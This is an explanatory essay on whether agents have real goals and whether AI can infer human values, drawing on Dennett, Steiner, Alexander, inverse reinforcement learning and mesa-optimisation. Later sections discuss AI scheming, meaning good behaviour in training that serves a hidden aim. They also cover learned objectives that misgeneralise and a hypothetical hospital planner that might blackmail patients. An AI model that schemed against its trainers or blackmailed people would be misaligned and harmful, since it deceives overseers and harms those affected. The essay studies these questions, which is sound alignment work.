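# Do agents have real goals beyond their behaviour, and are human values something an AI can infer?

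## Two simple machines and the question of what they want

People often explain behaviour by saying what something is trying to do. They say that a neighbour digs because she wants potatoes, or that a chess program gives up a knight because it is after the queen. In this broad sense, a goal or want is whatever a system is trying to bring about. Philosophers of mind have long argued over whether such talk describes something real in the system or is only a useful way to predict what it will do. The answer has practical importance for artificial intelligence researchers, some of whom hope to build machines that work out what people want and act on it. Such a machine can succeed only if there is something definite to work out.

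The argument is easiest to follow on machines so simple that nothing about their workings is hidden.

### A thermostat with blocked vents

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines might learn human values, described a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one set point and one output. The output runs the furnace only while the sensor reads below the set point. In an ordinary house, anyone can predict what the thermostat does by supposing that it wants the whole house at, say, 20 degrees. If someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the upstairs goes cold and the thermostat does nothing about the vents. It then acts as if it wanted only the downstairs, where its sensor is, at 20 degrees.

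Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagined a more drastic change, connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, which lowers the temperature further.

The thermostat and its policy stayed the same, although its behaviour, meaning what it did on particular days, varied with the house. A policy is the complete rule for what a system does in each situation, including situations that never arise. The thermostat's policy is to switch on below 20 and off at 20 or above. Yet an onlooker who had to name the machine's goal would have first said a warm house, then a warm ground floor, and finally a cold room.

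A utility function makes such guesses exact by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If U is the upstairs temperature and D is the downstairs temperature, the guess that the thermostat wants the whole house at 20 degrees becomes −(U − 20)² − (D − 20)², which is highest when both floors are at 20. The guess that it wants only the downstairs warm drops the first term. When the vents are open, the two floors warm and cool together, so both functions favour the same switching and no amount of watching would tell us which one is right. But if the vents are blocked, only the first function gives a reason to unblock them.

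Utility numbers imply less about an agent than they seem to. Levine recounts a classical theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. The theorem fixes that function only up to a change of scale and starting point, and it does not establish whether the agent contains anything resembling the numbers.

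Inaction is weak evidence about what a system wants when the system could not have acted. The thermostat does not clear the vents, but it has no arm to clear them with, and a person tied to a chair in the same house would not clear them either.

### A robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. At each step, its program moves it forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and computes the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue area and moves on. Someone watching would say that the robot destroys blue things. Perhaps it is a surgical robot and the blue is a dye that marks cancer cells, or perhaps a security agency built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

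Alexander then put the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of the robot. The camera passes over the projector without effect, then reaches the hologram and triggers the laser, which goes straight through. The robot does the same every time it enters the room. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector, which this robot's laser is able to do.

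With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot fires at yellow objects, because they now register as blue. Its program contains nothing about lenses, so it does not shoot the person who comes to fit the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and it does not correct for the lens afterwards.

Alexander's last variant adds human-level intelligence, but only in a side module with no access to the robot's code and no control over the laser. The module can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, so it might well conclude, as the onlooker did, that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even if the module is taught exactly how holograms work, the laser still fires at the hologram. If the lens is fitted, the module will notice that it is shooting yellow things, and may be horrified to find that it no longer has the will to destroy blue ones.

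The robot also shows how a reward function differs from a utility function. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as the sum over time of βᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess the rewards are easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw.

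At least two utility functions could describe the robot's goal. One gives a point whenever the amount of blue in the world falls, and the other gives a point for every shot fired while the camera detects blue. In a room of solid blue objects, the robot scores under both. In the hologram room, it scores nothing under the first and does well under the second. But a machine that maximised the second total would stay in the hologram room for good, since the target there never runs out, whereas Alexander's robot fires and rolls on. Alexander compared patching the function until it fits to overfitting a curve. He preferred to drop the goal altogether and call the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer."

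### Three questions that are easy to run together

Does the machine have a goal? If it does, is that goal determinate, meaning that there is a fact about what the goal is, so at most one of two rival descriptions is right? If there is such a fact, could anyone discover it?

A commenter disagreed with Alexander about whether the robot has a goal, arguing from control theory, the engineering study of devices that hold some quantity steady. The commenter objected that saying the robot has no goal because it merely runs a program is like saying it has no goal because it is merely made of atoms. On this account, the robot is a control system that fires its laser to bring the number of blue objects down to zero. A hologram defeats it in the way that a candle beside the sensor defeats a thermostat, by keeping the sensor at the set point while the rest of the room cools. Both devices are still control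 systems, even though they cannot handle these disturbances.

Alexander replied that a robot that truly had the goal of killing terrorists would do whatever it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-shooting robot does nothing to stop someone who approaches with a lens. The commenter thought this was too demanding a definition of "goal". Alexander then conceded that the robot does have goals on the commenter's weaker definition, but said that they do not hold steady across contexts and that the robot cannot reflect on them. The two therefore agreed about everything the robot would do, and much of their disagreement over whether it has a goal was about how much the definition should require.

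The machine's history may matter too. In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong considered the case where the robot had learned its habits by trial and error, with rewards for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a blue-minimiser after all, though a badly designed one.

Even if the robot has a goal, it is still an open question what that goal is. The commenter named the number of blue objects as the controlled quantity, but the camera registers blue light, and the hologram produces blue light without a blue object. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the same difficulty about a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. Does it want that piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still run if it could claim the cheese now but eat it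 only later? An experimenter could answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese. Others, such as whether a mouse that wants cheese with olives but never cheese alone counts as wanting cheese, look more like questions about how we choose to use the word. A goal would be determinate only if every question on which two rival descriptions of it disagree had an answer.

Suppose a second robot would shoot the projector but has never encountered a hologram. Its record so far could match that of Alexander's robot shot for shot. The two robots would still differ, but nobody who had only the recordings could know how. The intelligent side module couldn't know either, because it too has only the recordings. People seem to be better placed, since they can apparently tell what they want without first watching themselves act. How far this is true is a question for psychology, but if it were false,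 people would be in the same position as the side module.

### Why this matters for learning human values

Value learning aims to have an AI work out what people value from evidence about them, so that nobody has to specify it in full. The reference page *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) and describes an agent that weighs many possible sets of values by how likely each is to be right. The motive is that written instructions leave things out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very capable system told to cure cancer, an instruction that doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares also discusses an earlier suggestion, to have a machine produce as many signs of human happiness as it can, and points out that the easiest way to do so is to build vast numbers of small dolls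 that mimic happy people. If a rule against dolls were added, the system would just use the next easiest method.

The best-developed technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, given some assumption about how the agent plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy. The inverse method works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the results depend heavily on the assumption about planning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the standard methods assume the person acts nearly optimally, which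 is wrong for a film-watcher who is still sampling genres to find out what she likes. False beliefs also make preferences hard to infer. A man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

If an AI only had to imitate what people already do, these gaps would hardly matter, because it could copy the behaviour without inferring any goals. But the point of inferring a reward is to use it in new situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. People have shown an attitude to only a small part of the outcomes they care about, and a learner could match them perfectly on that part while getting everything else wrong. The problem already arises in robotics, where *GIFT* (2026)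 warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to situations outside its training data. The more of the world an AI can change, the more often it will face situations that no human choice has covered.

Some preferences are easy to infer. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because anyone can work that out from the wish to stay healthy. Alexander described a harder kind of case in Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), using the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander argued that moral outlooks similarly agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving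 to charity is good, but diverge wildly over what to do with unlimited power. Even for a single person, there may be no fact about which outlook they have been following in the cases where the outlooks agree.

What the learner should do depends on which of the three questions is causing the trouble. If a person's values are definite but hard to see, an unsure learner should gather better evidence, for instance by asking about cases further down the track. If there is no fact about which line the person was on, more evidence from the shared stretch will never produce one, so somebody has to choose what the learner does at the junction and defend that choice.

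There are three main views of where goals come from. Goal reductionists hold that behaviour comes first and that talk of goals only sorts its patterns, so a goal belongs to an observer's model of the system. Steiner takes this side, having concluded that people, like the thermostat, have no single set of true wants. Goal realists hold that goals are states inside an agent that explain its behaviour. The reflective view, which two commenters sketched under Alexander's post, is that human values depend on people's ability to examine, question and endorse their own desires, an ability the thermostat and the original robot lack.

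## The view that goals belong to the observer's model

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, from whom Steiner took the idea of an "intentional stance", thought that even if goals belong to an observer's model, observers cannot simply ascribe any goal to anything. He held that there is a fact about whether treating a system as an agent helps to predict it, and that people can get this fact wrong. But he denied that some deeper fact must settle every dispute about what the system wants.

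### Treating a thing as a rational agent

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. A cook uses a rough version of it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. If someone filled the clock with liquid helium, they would have to go back to physics, because they could no longer assume that it would work as designed.

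An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its surroundings and what it has been able to learn, and then what it ought to want. People's wants begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they think will secure these. The observer then predicts that the agent will do what would serve its wants if its beliefs were true. The observer may also attribute false beliefs or self-destructive desires to the agent, but each needs its own explanation.

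The method often narrows the options without picking out a single action. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, but Dennett reckoned that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

Dennett also tried the method on the lectern in the room where he was speaking. He imagined that it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He did not count the lectern as a real believer, because everyone already knew that it would do nothing and he had made up the belief and the desire to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the method often gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by other means.

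Dennett then claimed that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. On this test, a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is very large. A thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its states about heat in particular. Dennett imagined improving it step by step, giving it an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear to hear them say they are cold, enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. After each addition, the device would fit fewer other jobs, and observers would have fewer sensible ways to interpret its states. Eventually only one interpretation would be left in practice, although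 Dennett insisted that the facts never rule out all the others in principle.

### Patterns that a perfect physicist could miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view with a thought experiment about Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do from the motions of particles. The Martians would not need to attribute beliefs or desires to people, just as engineers don't need to attribute them to thermostats. Nozick asked whether human beliefs and desires would then exist only for observers who can't make such predictions.

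Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But countless other movements, or an email from a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed something about the world. In another example, a woman answers the phone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying the bottle of wine she asked for. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

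In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gave a test for whether a pattern is real, using pictures made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture looks like a bar code. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule "ten black, ten white" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

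A pattern can pass the test despite a lot of noise. If noise has flipped one dot in a hundred, the standard formula from information theory puts the list of exceptions at about 73 bits. If it has flipped a quarter of the dots, the list takes about 730 bits, which still leaves the whole description shorter than 900 bits. If it has flipped half of them, the list alone takes all 900 bits, and the picture no longer contains the bar code, even if a bar-code program produced it.

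Dennett's most elaborate example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and every cell is visible. A computer can be built out of these cells and made to play chess. One estimate put a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer at about ten trillion cells. Someone who knows how to read the cells as chess moves can predict what the grid will do next by working out White's best move, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The grid has no separate component for "wanting to win", but treating it as a chess player saves an enormous amount of computation.

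Saving effort cannot be the only test if the observer does the hard work of setting up the translation. With a complicated enough code, a person could read a chess game into the raindrops on a window. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter criterion that counts how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. When a system really has the pattern, a short computer program can interpret it. The raindrops would presumably fail, since their code would have to contain the game. Millhouse's version is more realist than Dennett's, and it gives a reductionist a principled reason to deny that the lectern has goals.

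### Two good interpretations and nothing to choose between them

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two men, Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for predicting a woman called Ella. The schemes match on most of what she believes and wants, but they simplify her in different ways and so sometimes lead to different bets. Each man wins some of these bets, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his scheme. Both treat their misses as noise, and both do far better than chance.

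Brown's scheme might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself when Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown's prediction was right, but Jones is as entitled to dismiss his own error as noise as Brown was when he wrongly predicted her order in a restaurant. Dennett thought some interpretations are simply wrong, such as one that can be saved only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But he also thought that two compact, reliable schemes could disagree about crucial cases forever, with no deeper fact to determine which one described her real beliefs.

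Dennett granted that a close enough look at Ella in the last seconds would have favoured Brown, but answered that anyone who looks that closely has dropped the intentional stance for the physical or design stance. That is true, but a realist will reply that the deciding fact was at that level all along. Dennett's conclusion that the choice between the schemes is indeterminate therefore depends on a guess about brains. If Ella's brain held a clean copy of the pattern, with the noise added afterwards, one scheme could match the copy better than the other. Dennett acknowledged that the indeterminacy is a stable possibility only if that picture of the brain is wrong. In 1981 he had expected some loose version of the picture, with sentence-like structures in the head, to prove correct. He had also called the possibility of radically different interpretations of a human being practically negligible,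 comparing it to one long coded message having two unrelated solutions.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, made a separate argument based on how states get their meaning. He described an American drinks machine that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owners take that state to mean that a US quarter has arrived. Sometimes a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight produces the same state, which counts as a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Its coin detector cannot distinguish US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine works exactly as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter counts as a mistake.

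For Dennett, whether the state meant "quarter" or "balboa" when the machine accepted its first coin in Panama depends on why the machine was there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise had chosen it for its ability to detect balboas, then detecting balboas was already its function. If it had arrived by accident, its first acceptance meant nothing in particular. Examining the mechanism would not settle the question, because a machine built to order for Panama could be identical.

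Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle accepted this for drinks machines but denied it for people. They thought that human thoughts have meaning without any outside user assigning it. Dennett replied with a story about a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect their body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may come to pursue projects that its builder never imagined. If its purposes are still only borrowed from the builder, then human purposes are borrowed too, since natural selection built people as vehicles for their genes. Dennett concluded that when two accounts of what an organ or a mental state is for are equally well supported, neither is the true one, since natural selection has no thoughts that anyone could consult.

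Dennett did not present this as a refutation, and his argument is weakest where it moves from machines to people. A person can look at the coins, learn what they are worth and change her mind about which ones to take, whereas the drinks machine cannot find out that it is in Panama. By Dennett's own account of the improved thermostat, that sensitivity greatly reduces the number of interpretations that fit. His argument makes it doubtful that only one interpretation ever remains, but it gives little idea of how many fit a person.

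### Steiner's argument from levels of idealisation

Steiner's argument suggests that, for human values, the slack is large. It starts with the thermostat, which seemed to have a goal for the whole house until someone blocked the vents, and then only for the downstairs. Another change in the surroundings will break the narrower model too, and with each repair the model describes the machine more concretely and less like an agent. Eventually the model reads something like "it wants to raise its output when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial," where "wants" adds nothing and the observer may as well use physics.

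Steiner then applied the same steps to people, using himself as the example. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are within reach, he eats those, so an observer has to change the model to "Charlie wants to eat things that taste good." If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave as if he wants more heroin, and to predict that, the observer has to describe his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

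Steiner argued that the fruit-and-vegetables model failed because the world had moved outside the range in which it worked, as a city map fails beyond the city limits. He did not think the Doritos had uncovered what the person had wanted all along. The more concrete model covers more cases, but that does not make it a better account of the person's values. If it did, the best account of all would be the chemical one, which contains no values. Steiner concluded that there is no level of idealisation at which a person's true values are found.

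He extended the point in *The AI is the model* (2019). Suppose Steiner wants to go to the gym, and an AI predicts the world by tracking atoms. He doesn't want any particular arrangement of atoms. The AI can represent what he wants only if it also has rough concepts of Steiner, of going and of a gym, at a level where they fit together. An AI that models a want therefore has to model much of the world as the person sees it, and Steiner again saw no uniquely correct level for doing so.

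The argument is strongest against attempts to infer values from behaviour by finding the model that predicts best over the widest range of situations. It is weaker as a comparison between people and thermostats. A thermostat can't keep the upstairs warm if a vent is blocked, whereas a person who finds it cold will look for the cause, then clear the vent or buy a heater. "She wants the house warm" still predicts what she does after hundreds of changes that would make any simple rule about switches and voltages fail. The word "wants" is therefore much more useful for predicting her behaviour than the thermostat's, although heroin would still make the model fail.

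Some levels of description can still be better than others, even if no single level is the true one. A commenter on Steiner's post said that if God had ordained some true values, their most natural description could be at any level, including chemistry. But if the aim is to extend what people ordinarily mean by "our values", a short description in chemical terms would almost certainly be bad. This gives an observer a reason to prefer some models, though the reason comes from what people mean by "values" and not from the models' predictive success.

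### Behaviour first, goals afterwards

A more recent version of the view came out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to the worry that an AI might scheme, which means behaving well in training for the sake of a hidden aim. One argument for this worry is that far more hidden aims than honest ones would lead an AI to behave well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. This argument treats training as if it picked a goal at random and the goal then determined the AI's behaviour.

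Belrose and Pope rejected that order of events. They argued that an AI learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and that people may then sum up some of its behaviour by saying that it has a goal. The AI might also come to describe itself this way, but the behaviour would still have come first. They called this position goal reductionism and named Dennett among the philosophers who hold some form of it. If they are right, nobody can estimate the chance of scheming by counting goals, because training never picked one.

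Belrose and Pope's position differs from Dennett's in emphasis, and sometimes in substance. They wrote as though describing a system in terms of goals were optional. Dennett agreed that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but thought that those who don't can miss something real. He also thought that beliefs and desires have causal power. In *Real Patterns*, he pointed out that a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that the best explanation is what passers-by come to believe when they read it. Dennett allowed that brains might contain something resembling the beliefs and desires people ascribe, while Belrose and Pope argued that even an explicit objective inside an AI may reveal little about what the whole system pursues.

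Belrose and Pope were close to him on whether goals have exact contents. Fodor had asked what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at dots eats as well as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, took it as a problem for the idea that the frog has an exact aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and they thought training an AI likewise only has to produce good behaviour in the situations it is likely to meet.

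The phrase "likely to meet" matters more for a powerful AI than for a frog. A frog in a pond rarely meets a lead pellet, so it hardly matters whether it is after flies or dots. A powerful AI could bring about situations unlike anything in its training, where two descriptions of its goal would imply different outcomes. Belrose and Pope acknowledged that nobody knows which of an AI's learned patterns will determine its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Goal reductionism replaces the question of what the AI really wants with the question of what it would do. The new question is clearer, but it may be just as hard to answer in the cases where people most need an answer.

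### Could such a model predict its own author?

A commenter on Steiner's post considered a model that treats humans as complicated thermostats, responding to stimuli according to a flowchart. The commenter thought this model would never predict that a human would write an essay claiming that humans are complicated thermostats, and argued that any model of people rich enough to predict its own invention would have to treat at least some of them as agents.

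As a counterexample, Steiner offered a model of every particle in a person's body, which would reproduce everything the person does, including writing essays, without mentioning wants. The commenter replied that this would take an absurd amount of computation, and that no human could use physics to predict that humans would invent physics. Steiner then suggested a simpler alternative, a psychological model in which several parts jointly produce the effects usually credited to wants, sometimes reinforcing and sometimes opposing one another. Such a model might predict everything people say about wanting even though no single part represented a want. If it worked well, the evidence would not favour models that include agents.

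The commenter answered with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Most observers could not predict his play with a mechanical model of him, because the model would have to find moves as strong as his. Yet almost anyone can predict that he would beat a randomly chosen chess player, knowing only that he wants to win and is much better than his opponent at finding moves that lead to a win. If the opponent defends well on one side of the board, Kasparov will look for a way through on the other. The possible games differ in nearly every move, but Kasparov wins nearly all of them, and the observer is predicting only the result.

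By Dennett's test, Kasparov's wanting to win is a real pattern. Attributing that want to him saves a vast amount of calculation, and the prediction that he will win survives changes in the opponent's moves that would ruin a move-by-move forecast. The commenter conceded that a table of past results would also predict the win. But the table is no help if the organisers announce that today's prize will go to the loser, whereas someone who thinks about what Kasparov wants at least knows to ask whether he wants the victory or the money. We can't tell from his earlier games, because both wants led to the same play. The pattern can therefore be real even though the behaviour so far fits more than one account of what he wants.

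So the objection is a good one against anyone who says that talk of wants is useless. It is a weak one against Steiner, who agreed that people want things in the ordinary sense that models that include wants are useful for predicting people. The objection also concerns the limits of what human observers can compute, and the commenter allowed that an AI might be able to do without the intentional stance.

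### What "bad" means if nobody really wants anything

The same commenter also objected with a short dialogue. Someone says that humans do not want things and that it would be bad to build an AI on the assumption that they do. When asked what "bad" means, the speaker says it means failing to bring about what the people concerned collectively want. When asked what "want" means, the speaker has no answer. The commenter argued that anyone who sets out to build an AI wants something from it, so the question of what to build already involves a notion of wanting.

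Dennett noted that if one of his imagined Martians bets against a human on what will happen next, it is already treating the human as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He thought that creatures who predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, but he did not infer that the stance always gives a single answer.

Steiner replied by distinguishing ordinary wanting from what he called Really Wanting, which would require one privileged rule for deriving what a person wants from their physical state. He denied only that such a rule exists. When he calls an outcome bad, he means that it goes against what he wants in the ordinary sense, according to his current model of himself. In his continuation of the dialogue, the questioner suggests that this self-model must then be the privileged one, and that an AI could look it up. Steiner answers that he has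 several models of himself, all vague and fallible, so looking them up would not produce a unique result.

The questioner tried again with the train lines that run together and then divide, arguing that the line a person finally takes must show which one they really wanted. Steiner replied that "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" is no help to someone who is still deciding. This is a good reply, because a person at the junction is looking for a reason to choose one line over the other, and either choice would satisfy that rule.

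By the end of the exchange, the commenter agreed that nobody can infer a person's wants directly from their physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy. But the commenter said that some of a person's self-models are better than others, and that the brain must have some way of weighing them when they conflict. If that process does nothing important, an algorithm could replace it, but if it is important, learning how it works might be the first task for anyone who hopes to teach human values to a machine. The process would be a feature of the person's brain that could be discovered whichever model an observer preferred.

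## The view that goals are real states inside the agent

Goal realists expect to find a process like that. They think an agent's goal helps cause the agent's behaviour, much as the address entered in a satnav helps cause the route, and that the goal existed before any observer described it.

### Two robots and a blocked corridor

Suppose a company trains two robots to reach a door in each of the same hundred mazes. The first robot keeps a map, works out where each possible route would lead and takes one that ends at a door. The second has a list of turns for each maze. Both take identical routes through the hundred mazes. If someone then bricks up a corridor on their route, the first robot marks the wall on its map and looks for another way round, while the second keeps following its list and drives into the bricks.

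The realist argues that the robots already differed before the wall went up, because only one contained a description of a result and a procedure for finding actions that lead to it.

Goal reductionists can accept the difference without mentioning goals. The robots have different policies, because a policy specifies what a robot would do if a corridor were blocked, even if none ever is. In a note to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They say a change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences.

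A third robot complicates this. Its list of turns covers every maze and every blockage, and each entry matches the route the planning robot would take, so the two robots have the same policy. Nobody will build the third robot, because a single maze with forty corridors, each open or blocked, would need about 1.1 trillion entries. But if an engineer changed "door" to "window" in the planner's memory, the planner would head for windows in every maze, whereas redirecting the third robot would require rewriting its list. Two machines with the same policy can therefore respond differently to the same kind of repair, which matters to anyone who intends to keep training them.

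### The stored objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition concerns the algorithm that the system runs, so two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in whether they are optimisers.

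Hubinger and colleagues would say that a bottle cap has a purpose, which is what somebody optimised it to do, but no goal. Its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, while the cap itself does no searching. Every trained AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it also has a goal only if training happened to produce something that does some optimising of its own.

Such a system scores its options on a function that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call this function the mesa-objective, and it may differ from the function that training used to score the system. They also define a behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because a function that gives 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else fits it perfectly, but that function is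 useless for prediction. A behavioural objective is more likely to be useful when a stored objective produces the behaviour.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores throughout training. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to the door, or it may go just as skilfully to something red.

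Two utility functions also fitted the thermostat equally well while the vents were open, but nothing inside it favoured either one. If the maze agent does search, then something in it tests each route either for a door or for redness before it has met a blue door. This is the best case for saying that a goal can be determinate even when all the behaviour so far fits two descriptions.

### Can a goal be separated from everything else?

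The planning robot is unusually tidy because one word in its memory holds its goal. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith describes this as a goal slot attached to a goal-pursuing engine. The engine includes the agent's knowledge of the world and its ability to work out means to ends, and changing the slot makes the engine pursue a different goal. A messy agent appears to have a goal because of a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, so it is hard to say where its wants stop and its beliefs or skills begin.

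Carlsmith illustrates this messiness with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so that he can give his wages to animal charities. Fred cares about neither animals nor wages, but enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally fit and clever, yet Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would push animals into cages more gently and be distracted by horror. Bob cannot adopt the goal of doing the job well without his compassion affecting how he works.

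Belrose and Pope expect trained AIs to lack a separate slot for goals, because such a slot is inefficient. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system that can take on any goal has to learn and keep information irrelevant to its current goal, and has to give up shortcuts that work for only one task.

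Carlsmith accepts that shortcuts are useful. A bond trader with good instincts will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. But people can also often do a new task decently on the first attempt, working from a description. They must therefore have some kind of reasoning engine that accepts new goals, and Carlsmith thinks that AIs able to match people across many tasks will need one too. He places people somewhere between relying on shortcuts and reasoning from goals, since someone may not want a cookie until he passes the jar and finds himself reaching for it.

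He also answered Belrose and Pope with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has in mind both that goal and how the ticket serves it. Goal reductionism seems to get this backwards.

The example is convincing for a short-term goal. If the airline cancelled the flight, the same goal would explain why he looked up trains. But someone might hold the goal of going to New York for only a week and drop it on arrival. The example doesn't establish that people also store a set of final goals from which all such plans derive, and those are the goals that would be most useful for a value learner to find. Carlsmith himself isn't committed to a tidy picture of goals. He considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment as a whole could be misguided.

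### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope's further objection applies even to a system with an explicit objective. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose N plans for its operations. A classifier trained on past plans estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital uses the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches over plans and scores them on an explicit objective. Does it therefore want to avoid lawsuits, so much that it would blackmail patients who might sue?

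When N is small, the chosen plan depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. Choosing the best of N proposals can make a plan at most N times as likely as it was in a single proposal. If the language model suggests blackmail in one of every billion proposals, a planner that compares a thousand proposals will choose blackmail in at most one of every million runs.

With an enormous N this protection disappears, and the argument depends on which plans the classifier scores highest. Belrose and Pope expect these to be absurd rather than cunning. One such plan might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. The classifier has learned only which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past, so a plan that mentions blackmail would score better if it mentioned checking procedures or cleaning instead.

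A realist can reply that the planner successfully pursued its stored objective, which was the classifier's score. "Avoid lawsuits" was only people's label for that score. The classifier scores a plan by its resemblance to old plans and does not predict what patients or lawyers would do next. If the hospital replaced it with a model that predicted this well, blackmail might start to score well.

Belrose and Pope anticipated that critics would find their planner too simple. They answered that any real inner optimiser would still use scores to select among internal computations, and that extra machinery would only add biases, pulling the behaviour further from the stored objective. This last step doesn't follow, because the maze robot's map is extra machinery, and it lets the robot reach the door even when a corridor is blocked.

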